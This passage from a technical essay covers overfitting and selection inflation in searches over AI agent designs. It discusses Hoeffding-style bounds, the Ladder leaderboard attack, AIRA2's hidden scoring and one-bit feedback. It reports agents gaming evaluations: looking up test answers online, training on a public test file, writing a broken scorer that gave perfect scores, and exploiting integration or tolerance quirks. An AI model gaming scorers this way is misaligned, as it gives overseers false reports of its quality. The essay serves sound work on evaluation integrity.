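where both leads are distances from the average candidate, not from the runner-up. With *τ* = 2 points and *σ* = 2.45, the fraction is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4, so a 6-point lead is worth about 2.4 points. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*. It is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler proposed as a remedy for the curse.

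The variance of the observed scores is roughly *τ² + σ²*, so subtracting the noise variance *σ²* gives an estimate of *τ²*. Scores with a standard deviation of 3.16 points have a variance of 10. With a noise variance of 6, the estimate of *τ²* is 4, which makes *τ* 2 points.

The formula does not include the number of candidates, because it matters only through the size of the observed lead. Under these assumptions, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's expected true lead from 3.2 points to 4.1, so the larger search does find a better design. It also raises the inflation from 4.8 points to 6.2.

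| Candidates | Equally good, independent errors | Equally good, differing on 10% of tasks | True quality varies (*τ* = 2), independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

*Average selection inflation in percentage points, for 400 tasks and a success rate near 60%.*

The formula assumes that true quality and noise both follow normal distributions, that every candidate has the same noise, that the errors are independent, and that the average candidate is a sensible reference for the winner. Design searches break these assumptions. If a tenth of the candidates crash and score 0 while the rest score about 60, the scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points and the fraction is 0.98, so the formula makes almost no correction. But the crashes are not evidence of how much the working candidates differ, so the estimate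 should exclude them. Later candidates also descend from earlier winners, which makes the average of the whole archive a poor reference for them. It makes more sense to compare a late candidate with others of its own generation. When candidates share much of their noise, *σ* should include only the part that differs between them. In the 10% example that part is 1.12 points, and the same 6-point lead corresponds to an estimated true lead of about 4.6 points.

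### Composite scores and the noisiest contribution

Each measure in a weighted sum adds its own noise, multiplied by its weight. The customer-service score, for example, is 0.7 × accuracy + 0.2 × economy + 0.1 × safety. Suppose accuracy, measured on 400 tasks, has a standard error of 2.45 points. Safety, measured on 50 requests with a true safe rate of 90%, has a standard error of 4.2 points, and economy has a standard error of 1 point. Multiplied by their weights, these errors become 1.71, 0.42 and 0.20 points. If they are independent, the composite has a standard error of √(1.71² + 0.42² + 0.20²), or 1.78 points, and accuracy contributes 93% of the composite's variance.

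Luck in accuracy can therefore outweigh a real difference in safety. An agent whose true safety is ten points lower loses one point of the composite, less than the 1.71 points by which accuracy typically varies by chance. If two agents differ only in this way and their errors are independent, the search will select the less safe one about 35% of the time.

Selection also inflates some measures more than others. Among 100 equally good candidates, the winner's composite score is on average 4.5 points too high, its accuracy 5.9, its safety 2.5 and its economy 0.3. Safety is inflated this much despite its small weight because its measurement is so noisy. How much a measure's noise affects the choice depends on its weight multiplied by its error, so a measure with a low weight can still dominate the choice if it rests on a dozen judgements by a language model.

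Adding 50 accuracy tasks per candidate would reduce the composite's error from 1.78 to 1.68 points, while adding 50 safety requests would reduce it only to 1.75, so accuracy tasks are the better use of extra tests for ranking by this formula. If candidates must also pass a safety gate, the safety test needs enough requests to make the gate reliable, whatever safety's weight in the composite.

### When each proposal depends on earlier scores

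The analysis so far treats the candidates as if they were fixed before anyone looked at the test tasks. In a design search, the proposer uses earlier scores to develop new candidates, which can make the inflation far worse.

For candidates fixed in advance there is a simple guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that a pass rate measured on *N* random cases overstates the true rate by more than *ε* with probability at most exp(−2*ε*²*N*). For *k* candidates, the chance that any of them does so is at most *k* times that. Setting this chance to *β* and solving gives

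*ε = √( ln(k/β) / 2N )*,

which grows only with the square root of the logarithm of *k*. On a test set as large as ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a sharper version of the same calculation lets Mania and colleagues guarantee that 257,397 models with typical accuracy would all score within one point of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

Once the proposer sees results, one has to count every candidate it might have proposed. After *k* bits of feedback there are at most 2^*k* possible histories, and each leads to its own next candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this counting argument for data analysis in general. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, applies it to a (1+1) loop, where each comparison with the incumbent reveals one bit. With 2^(*k*+1) in place of *k*, the logarithm becomes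 linear in *k*:

*ε = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )*.

The first guarantee is of order √(ln *k* / *N*) and the second is of order √(*k* / *N*). Their values for 400 test cases and 95% confidence are below.

| *k* | *k* candidates fixed in advance | After *k* bits of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 9.7 points | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 11.1 points | 93 points |

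A guarantee that the true rate is no more than 93 points below the measured one is too loose to be useful, and more detailed feedback loosens it further. A pass count on 400 tasks can take 401 values, so it carries up to about 8.6 bits per candidate, while a list of which tasks failed can carry up to 400 bits. Gallego calculates that guaranteeing the score from a ten-round search to within a tenth of the score range would require about 530 test cases if the proposer learned one bit per round, and about 67,000 if it saw three full-precision numbers per round. Showing the proposer its failed runs, as GRAFT does, therefore weakens the guarantee, because the proposer learns much more about the particular test cases from them than from a pass count.

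### An attack that reaches the worst case

These are upper limits, and a limit can be needlessly cautious. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that the rate of √(*k* / *N*) is achievable, with an attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Contestants there submit a list of predicted labels, each 0 or 1, and the site returns a score that reveals the share they got right. The attacker needs no model and no data:

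1. Submit *k* lists of coin flips and note their scores, which all lie near 50%.
2. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each test case, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.
4. Submit the result of the vote.

With 400 test cases, the score of a list of coin flips has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the lists that survive step 2 are right about 52% of the time on average. These small advantages add up in a vote, while the errors tend to cancel. The vote scores about 61% if the attacker starts with 100 lists and about 81% with 1,000, whereas the best single list would have scored only about 56% or 58%. The true accuracy is still 50%, since coin flips carry no information about cases outside the leaderboard. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score this much.

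Blum and Hardt tried the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission's public score was far above its score on the other 8,000, which stayed close to 50%. They propose releasing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

An honest analyst can do much the same by accident. Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to them, and set half the examples aside as a holdout set. Their simulated analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest in a simple vote. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The holdout score was inflated because the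 analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, which in effect made it more training data.

### What the attack needs from the proposer

Both examples work because the final design can combine many small lucky gains, each tied to particular test cases. This is easy when a submission is just a list of labels. A program or agent has to produce its answers by running, so it can combine gains this way only if it can somehow distinguish the cases.

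Gallego states this condition as a *richness* assumption. A program must be able to sort the cases into groups that are equally common in the long run, and for any choice of groups there must be a candidate that does better on those and correspondingly worse on others. The attack then takes the groups in pairs. For each pair it asks whether a candidate that is good on the first group and bad on the second outscores a neutral one. The answer reveals which group happens to have more cases in the test set. The final candidate is good on the over-represented group of every pair and bad on the other. Its true quality is exactly the neutral candidate's, but its measured score is higher. With 400 cases in 100 groups, and a candidate that gains or loses half the score range on each group, 50 comparisons are enough to raise the score by about 14 points on average. (The general bound in the proof is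 more cautious and guarantees only about 3.)

A language model asked to improve an agent does not do this deliberately, and it could do it only if the cases had recognisable features. Tasks usually do differ visibly, for example in length, topic or format. The search might add one instruction for questions about dates and another for tables with missing values, and keep each because the score went up. Some of these edits will help on new tasks, and some will have helped only by chance. In Gallego's own experiments with graphics-processor code, models wrote code tailored to the tested cases without being prompted to cheat. A realistic search therefore probably falls somewhere between the two rates, but neither formula can be used to work out where.

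### Reused benchmarks overfitted less than the theory allows

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for nearly a decade, and worst-case theory gave good reason to distrust the results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested them in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test sets and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

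The details of the accuracy drops suggest a cause other than overfitting. The models kept almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If tuning to the old images had caused the drops, later models, which had benefited from more tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. The drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on how the test set is collected, which makes it weak evidence about the exact size of any overfitting.

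*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided this problem by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random, shows contestants their score on the public part, and ranks them at the end on the private part. Public and private scores agreed closely in most competitions. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, the two scores differed by about one point at most among the top tenth of entries. One of these competitions drew 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public test cases and showed little sign of overfitting even among the top entries. If one attacker had made all those submissions using the voting trick, coin flips would have reached about 58% on a balanced two-class problem.

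Part of the explanation is that the models are similar. Another part, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people learn little about the test set when they only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) attribute the result to successful strategies being simple enough to describe in a few words.

This is less reassuring for design searches with small test sets. The competitions with large gaps between public and private scores mostly had small test sets, one with only 90 public cases, or splits that were not random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, though they say a firm recommendation would need broader study. Many searches over agents use 50 to 500 examples. They can also run hundreds of adaptive rounds in a day, whereas Kaggle limits how often contestants submit. The programming-contest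 searches described earlier, several of which overfitted, are a closer comparison for these searches than ImageNet is.

### What to compute before a run

The first step is to estimate the noise in the scores. A single pass rate *p* on *N* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), but a search mostly compares candidates on the same tasks, so the noise in their difference is more useful. To estimate it, one can score the starting design and a few edited versions, then find the share *d* of tasks on which an edited version and the original get different results. For two designs of about equal quality, the standard error of the difference is √(*d*/*N*), or 1.58 points when *d* = 0.10 and *N* = 400. For a composite that averages over tasks, it is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by √*N*. The paired *t*-test uses this standard error, and Blum and Hardt recommend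 it for comparing submissions because related models make many of the same errors. They used the test to compare the top ten public entries of one Kaggle competition on private data. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

*N* should count independent cases. One of the outlying Kaggle competitions had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Likewise, 400 software bugs from ten projects provide less information than 400 bugs from 400 projects.

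The candidate total should cover every design the scorer evaluated on these tasks, including discarded designs and those from abandoned runs. For example, picking the best of ten runs of 100 candidates each is a search over 1,000 candidates.

These two figures determine the smallest credible lead. If no candidate is better than the starting design, the best of 10 will lead it by more than 2.57 standard errors in at most about 5% of searches. The corresponding threshold is 3.28 standard errors for 100 candidates and 3.88 for 1,000. With a standard error of 1.58 points, the three thresholds are 4.1, 5.2 and 6.1 points. If a gain of 3 points would be valuable and the plan is to try 100 candidates, 400 tasks are too few. About 1,200 tasks would bring the threshold down to 3 points. With about 1,900, the threshold would be low enough for a design that is truly 3 points better to pass it four times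 in five.

These thresholds still assume that the candidates were fixed in advance. A lead below the threshold could easily be luck, even if the proposer had ignored every score. A larger lead rules out that simple kind of luck, but the proposer may have built it up from many small adjustments to these tasks. Testing on tasks that the search has never used is the only way to tell.

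## Separating the data that guides the search from the data that picks the winner

A firm that has kept back a batch of unused tasks can't use the same batch both to choose among the finalists and to report how good the chosen one is. If it scores five equally good finalists on 400 fresh tasks, with a success rate near 60% and independent errors, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, for the same reason that the search score was too high. The firm therefore needs separate data for each decision, and has to divide the data before the search begins.

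### Four sets of data

| Data | Purpose | What the proposing model sees | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting models, writing and debugging candidates | Cases and answers | Unlimited |
| Search | Deciding which candidates survive | At most a score per candidate | A fixed number of scorings |
| Selection | Choosing the final candidate | Nothing | Once, after the search ends |
| Test | Estimating the winner's quality | Nothing | Once, for the winner and the starting design |

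Machine-learning papers often use "validation data" for the search set, the selection set, or one set used for both, so it helps to check which one the term refers to.

Scoring the finalists on a separate selection set removes the advantage of a candidate that led the search because it happened to suit the search tasks. It makes sense to rescore only a shortlist, since the search scores already help identify weak candidates.

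The split between search cases and test cases has to stay the same for the whole project. Every candidate in every run should be scored on the same search cases, and related cases should go in the same set. If bugs from one software project appear in both sets, a design that suits that project will do well on both. The scorer should run outside the candidates' environment, and the answers should never be in that environment, because telling candidates not to look at them is a much weaker safeguard than keeping them out.

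The number of scorings also needs a limit set in advance. The search should run several times with different random seeds, because one run is weak evidence of how well a search method works. In one medical-imaging competition in the AIRA2 experiments below, three runs of the same system beat 33% of human entrants on average after 72 hours, with a 95% interval from 5% to 89%. If every run uses the same division of the data, an unusually easy search set can inflate all of their scores, even when the runs agree.

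### How self-reported scores mislead a search

In many systems that search for machine-learning pipelines, the agent that writes a pipeline also splits the training data, computes the validation score and reports it. AIRA-dojo worked this way on MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its predictions would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. When the system's developers chose the final submission by test score instead of validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's successor to AIRA-dojo.

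The *selection gap* is the test performance lost by picking the final candidate on validation data rather than test data. It overstates how much a better choice could recover, because the best test score is the highest of many noisy measurements.

Some of the gap arises because each candidate draws its own validation set. In the earlier example of 100 equally good agents, selection inflation was only 2.8 points when all of them were scored on the same 400 tasks, because their results differed on only 10% of those tasks. If each agent drew its own 400 tasks, some would get easier sets than others, so the search would partly reward lucky draws and the inflation would return to 6.1 points.

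Faulty scoring code can do more damage than an easy draw. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, one agent stored the true outcomes as column names but set up the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a perfect log loss of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that used this score would keep the design as its best candidate for the rest of the run, because no other design could beat it.

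### AIRA2's hidden, consistent evaluation

AIRA2 scores candidates outside the agents' control. Before the search, its developers randomly split each competition's labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for selection, and they use the same split for all runs. Agents see all the training data, but not the labels in the other two parts. The controlling program runs each pipeline an agent submits in a separate container, an isolated software environment, and returns only its score on the search data. After the search, the program picks the candidate with the best score on the selection data. The final result comes from the competition's own test set.

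Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions, with three 72-hour runs per competition. Eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), and all used Gemini 3.0 Pro. The main measure was *percentile rank*, the share of human entrants that a submission beats. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
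|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single model calls in place of agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

*Mean percentile rank, with standard errors between 3.4 and 4.3 points.*

Returning to self-reported scores lowered performance at 72 hours more than removing any other component did. That version also stopped improving after the first day, while the full system gained another 4.2 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe its performance as peaking early and then degrading. The results in the table are closer to a stall, since the fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard error and the medal rate rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%.

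The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the benefit. Its discussion puts it at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the percentile ranks in its results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. The two sets of figures may have been averaged differently. The medal rates for the self-reporting version fit a total of 101 runs, not the 90 expected from three runs of each of 30 competitions, so one of the calculations may have given some competitions more weight than others. Both sets support the same conclusion. A difference of 19.7 points would be more than three times its standard error even if the two versions' errors were independent.

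With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full AIRA2 system scored 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72, while the best rival scored 72.7 after 24 hours. This comparison is weak evidence about the evaluation protocol, because AIRA2 used eight GPUs and its rivals used one or two.

Keeping the test answers out of the agent's folder doesn't help if the agent can find them on the internet. The team also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code of those 11 solutions, they found clean methods in only 6. In a task on financial questions, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the test answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78. In another task, it trained on a public file that was the benchmark's test set.

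### Whether noise explains the earlier overfitting

The developers of AIRA-dojo blamed overfitting for the poor results of long searches, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noise in the evaluation. They first reproduced the problem with self-reported scores, then showed that it disappeared under fixed, hidden scoring. They reason that if the agents had been overfitting the search data, choosing the final candidate by its search score should have given worse test results as the search went on. Instead, test results kept improving. Choosing the final candidate on the unseen selection data made only a marginal difference, and the remaining gap to the best test score was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72.

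The disagreement is partly about terminology, since selecting a design because a lucky validation set inflated its score is a form of overfitting to the evaluation. The disputed claim is that the agents had adapted their designs to particular cases. The distinction matters in practice because scoring every design on the same cases removes much of the luck but would not stop agents from adapting their designs to those cases.

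The comparison of the two selection methods shows that the final choice lost little by reusing the search scores, which is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion. Both methods choose from the same archive, and the search data shaped every candidate in it. If the search spent much of its time on edits that suited only the search data, a fresh selection set could not recover the better designs that the search never produced.

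Rising test performance doesn't rule out overfitting either. In the invented bug-repair example, agent A gained 20 points on fresh bugs but 30 on the search bugs, so it improved and overfitted at the same time. A more direct check would be to track whether the gap between search score and test score grows during the run.

It is also unclear which part of the protocol helped, because the version with self-reported scores removed the fixed data split, the hidden answers and the outside scorer all at once. "Noise" here includes both easy validation sets and bugs like the log-loss error, which averaging over more runs would not fix.

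The timing favours their explanation. The full system already led by 16.5 points after three hours, when the agents had had little time to adapt to the search data. Gradual adaptation should produce a gap that starts small and grows with the number of rounds, whereas lucky draws and broken scoring code can do harm almost immediately.

But fixed scoring does not always prevent overfitting. The programming-contest searches described earlier judged every candidate on the same public cases, and several still produced programs that did worse on the private ones. Those searches had far fewer cases than a typical Kaggle competition. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power. Noisy, self-reported evaluation seems to have caused most of the trouble in AIRA-dojo's setting, but a search with a few hundred cases and thousands of candidates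 could still overfit to those cases.

### One bit of feedback per candidate

Under AIRA2's protocol, the agents still receive a number after every submission, and each number carries some information about the search cases. Bertran and colleagues tested whether a search needs that much. Their method gives the agent a single bit:

1. Before the run, fix a maximum number of submissions, *T*, and of improvements, *K*.
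2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The scorer measures the model's error on the search data. If the error is lower than the best so far, the scorer stores the model as the new best and returns "improved". Otherwise it returns "not improved".
4. Repeat until the agent reaches either limit, then return the stored model.

The method is a variant of Blum and Hardt's leaderboard rule in which any improvement counts, however small, but the agent never learns its size.

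The gain is a guarantee that worsens slowly. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. By the *j*-th improvement, the agent has learned only which of the other *T* − 1 submissions were the remaining *j* − 1 improvements. The number of possible patterns is

*C_j = (T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! (T − j)!)*.

Each pattern leads to one particular model, which depends on the search data in no other way. The guarantee for candidates fixed in advance therefore applies to this whole list of possible models. With *N* search cases, every stored model's measured error is within

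*ε_j = √( ln(2·K·C_j / β) / 2N )*

of its true error, with probability at least 1 − *β*. For 5,000 cases, 50 submissions, 7 improvements and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, when there are about 14 million patterns. With only 400 cases, the same formula gives 8.4 and 16.6 points, so one-bit feedback doesn't make a small search set safe. Both limits must also be in place before the run. Choosing them afterwards to suit the result would invalidate the calculation.

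Bertran and colleagues tried this on eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, sentences to classify by sentiment, two sets of images to classify, and one dataset each for an image generator, a language model, and a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer. Claude Opus was the research agent in each case. The search sets held 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or 5 million tokens for the language model. On all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat agents given full scores when the results were tested on separate holdout data. Each method had three runs per dataset, so the comparison could easily miss a small disadvantage from one-bit feedback, but a large one seems unlikely.

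On the five classification tasks, a tighter form of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between search and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The researchers suggest that one bit of feedback is enough because the agent mostly chooses between very different approaches, and it can detect large differences without an exact score. If so, one-bit feedback should work less well late in a search, when the remaining gains are small, or when nearly every candidate fails. After forty "not improved" results, the agent still can't tell whether it came close. GRAFT's large gain on school mathematics came from showing the proposing model its failed answers, which contain more information than one bit can convey.

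The two ideas can be combined. A search could show the proposer failed runs in full on the training cases, which it is allowed to see anyway, and return only a single bit or a rounded score on the search cases. Neither study tested this combination, but it would give the proposer examples to learn from without revealing the cases used to decide which candidates survive.

### Reproducing a result from 32 tokens

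The same researchers devised a check on the finished design that uses three agents. The first, the explorer, searches for a good model with full numerical scores, for up to several hundred rounds. Whenever it reaches a new best, a second agent reads its records and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent starts fresh with this description and the training data, and has to train its own model without access to the explorer's code or the search data. The researchers then score that model on the search data and compare it with the explorer's.

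Thirty-two tokens are enough to describe a recipe, such as the type of network, the optimiser and a few settings, but far too few to describe the quirks of thousands of search cases. The third agent could not exploit those quirks anyway. If the new model does as well as the original, the gain probably came from the recipe. If it does much worse, the explorer may have fitted its model to the search data.

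The third agent came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 new bests. Descriptions of 64 tokens gave the same count. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short description apparently left out important details. With a blank description, the third agent did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so it needed information from the descriptions to match the later results.

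To test whether the check would detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause it. They told the explorer to maximise validation performance by any means and gave it every search case with its answer. For several datasets they also shrank the search set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the search data. For 38 of the 102 new best results, the explorer's result was more than 10% better on the search data than on the holdout. The third agents, now with 128-token descriptions, reproduced none of these 38, which gives the check a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, which gives a specificity of 91%.

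These figures apply to blatant overfitting, as the researchers acknowledge. The 5% allowance is relative, so a model with 94% accuracy passes if the copy comes within 4.7 points. An inflation of two or three points, which selection alone can cause, would go unnoticed. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where overfitting this severe should be rarer. If one winner in twenty were overfitted this badly, only about 36% of failed reproductions would be real cases of such overfitting.

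The short description also carries a weak formal guarantee. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and 5,000 search cases, the margin is about 20 points. The guarantee covers the copy, not the explorer's own model, so a user could deploy the copy if it does as well as the original. All eight datasets involved training a model by a recipe. A good agent harness or evolved heuristic may depend on many lines of exact code, in which case a failed reproduction would be weaker evidence of overfitting.

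### Attempts to narrow the selection gap

Changing how candidates are validated may also improve the final choice. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared three remedies on 29 MLE-bench competitions. Without any remedy, a coding agent built on GLM 5.2 worked in independent sessions of up to six hours each, for a total of 12 hours. The agent designed a separate validation in each session, and the program submitted the result with the best self-reported score.

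The first remedy added strict validation guidelines to the prompt. The second set aside a hidden validation set before each session. The third started with a short session that built a simple pipeline under strict guidelines. All later sessions began from that pipeline, so they shared a validation method.

| Remedy | Percentile of the submission chosen | Percentile of the best on the test | Selection gap |
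|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.56 | 67.99 | 5.43 |
| Strict guidelines | 63.74 | 67.57 | 3.83 |
| Hidden validation set | 61.55 | 66.03 | 4.48 |
| Shared baseline | 61.24 | 63.26 | 2.02 |

The shared baseline has the smallest gap, but its chosen submission also has the lowest score. The gap shrank mainly because the best candidates were worse. The best test result fell by 4.7 points, probably because sessions that start from the same pipeline explore fewer ideas, while the chosen submission's score fell by 1.3. A search that produced only one candidate would have no selection gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a search worked well.

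The user gets the chosen submission, and the 95% intervals for its performance overlap across all four versions. Brilliantov and colleagues warn that their study had too little statistical power for strong conclusions. Strict guidelines had the highest average and are very easy to add, so they are worth trying, but these data don't establish that they help.

The gap varied more between search methods. Over 24 hours, it was 6.8 points for independent sessions and 1.9 for a single long session, whose selected submission also scored higher (69.3 against 64.2). Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that scores within a single session are comparable because the validation split stays the same, whereas each independent session uses its own. This fits AIRA2's case for consistent scoring. They also note an untested prediction of their hypothesis, that the gap should grow with the number of different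 validation methods among the candidates, not with the number of candidates.

The weak result for the hidden validation set is surprising after AIRA2's gain of 13 to 20 points. Much of the difference is probably due to how the scores are used. In AIRA2 they decide which candidates become parents, so one false perfect score can misdirect days of work, whereas in the independent sessions they affect only the final pick. The models and time limits also differed, and a more careful agent may write fewer broken scorers. Hidden scoring is therefore likely to help most in the evolutionary searches discussed here, but AIRA2's figure comes from one system and may not carry over to others.

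### What the separation costs

Candidates can't learn from any case in the search, selection or test set. AIRA2 held out 20% of its training data and did not retrain its final models on the full set, though a user could do so once the choice is final. With the hidden validation set in the table above, the best test result was about two points lower, as one would expect from less training data, but the intervals again overlap. Someone also has to split the data for each task. Brilliantov and colleagues built their hidden set with the benchmark's own preparation scripts, so they regard it as a ceiling on what the approach can achieve, not a deployable method. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the preparation a one-time job that an agent could learn to do.

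A search over agent harnesses usually trains no model, so it needs few training cases. The other sets still have to share the available cases, and enlarging one shrinks another. A firm with 1,000 bugs might show 100 to the proposer, search on 400, select on 200 and test on 300. If two finalists get different results on 10% of bugs, the difference between their scores on the selection set has a standard error of 2.2 points. The firm could hardly detect a real difference of one point, so its choice between the two would be almost random.

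If there isn't enough data for four sets, the selection set is the one to drop. AIRA2 lost little by choosing the final candidate on its search data, and moving the selection set's 200 bugs to the search set would cut the noise in every comparison during the run by about 18%. The test set should stay, because without it the firm would have only a search score for the winner and couldn't tell how much of that score came from selection.

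## Protecting the scorer from exploitation

A trick that exploits the scorer will usually work on the search, selection and test sets alike, so keeping them separate doesn't protect against it. The scorer therefore has to resist exploitation from the first round of a search that tries hundreds of variations and keeps whichever scores highest.

### How one exploit takes over a search

When a faulty scorer gives a candidate the wrong score in a population search, the error also affects what the search tries next. Suppose an archive keeps the ten best candidates and chooses parents by the rank rule from the first section, with α = 1. A candidate with an exploit goes straight to rank 1 and becomes the parent of about 34% of new candidates. Each child is an edited copy of its parent, and if the edit leaves the exploit in place, the child scores about as high. Once candidates with exploits hold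 the top three ranks, they supply 63% of the parents, and with the top five they supply 78%. Each new candidate with an exploit also pushes a genuine candidate out of the archive.

An edit that removes the exploit lowers the score, so the search tends to discard the edit even if it improves the design. The exploit can also spread to unrelated candidates, because many systems show the language model other high-scoring programs as inspiration.

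The rank rule at least ignores the size of the score. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran searches on a standard packing problem, which is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. The best genuine packings score about 2.636. In some runs without a check for exploits, the highest score was above ten billion. A rule that chose parents in proportion to their scores would have picked that candidate almost every time.

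### Failed output that counts as a result

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven kinds of scorer failure from months of running prompt searches for contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. One search tested instructions for a judging model that rates code from 1 to 5, and scored each candidate by the average distance between the model's ratings and a set of reference ratings. One candidate replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judging model then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring code filled in a 3 for every missing rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original model's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the empty rubric.

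The same systems could also score good candidates too low. One edit led an agent to return correct findings as a list, but the scoring script required a different structure and crashed, which could give the candidate a score of zero. A harsh default like this does less harm than a lenient one, which can misdirect the whole run instead of losing one good candidate.

A failed candidate should therefore always score below the worst valid one. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, does this with negative scores. A reply with no edit gets −0.4, a program that produces no solution gets −0.2 and an invalid solution gets −0.1, while valid solutions score zero or more. The different values also show the user why candidates are failing, which makes a formatting problem like the one above easier to spot.

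The penalty has to apply to the total composite score. Otherwise, an agent that returns nothing can still earn points for being cheap and safe, as in the customer-service example.

### Numerical error and approximate checks

Georgiev and colleagues ran into a numerical exploit on the first problem they tried, out of 67. The score depended on integrals of a function, which the scorer estimated numerically, and they let AlphaEvolve propose any function. The search always produced highly irregular functions that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. The mathematicians write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integral of such a function is a finite sum, so the scorer can compute it without estimating the function's values between sample points.

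Tolerances have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Computers round decimals, so a scorer that checks whether circles overlap often allows a tiny overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that on the 26-circle problem, OpenEvolve allows 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve 10⁻⁷ and AlphaEvolve none. Shrinking every radius by the tolerance corrects for this, and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026 for 26 circles at 10⁻⁶. ThetaEvolve's best reported packing beats AlphaEvolve's by 0.00012, so it still leads after the correction. It differs from ShinkaEvolve's record by less than a millionth, a difference that is meaningful only if both scorers used the same tolerance.

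A fast approximate scorer can guide the search, and a stricter check can confirm the winner when the result matters. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. The scorer added up the overlaps between spheres in ordinary computer arithmetic, and Georgiev and colleagues needed a total below about 10⁻²⁰ to prove that an exact arrangement exists. They also studied a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. They estimate a volume of 1.84 for their design but guarantee only 1.81, which is still above their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

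A formal proof is even stronger. For one family of constructions, the team used another AI system to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This worked because the argument was long but elementary. The four-dimensional version was too hard for that system, and the team checked the proof of that version by hand.

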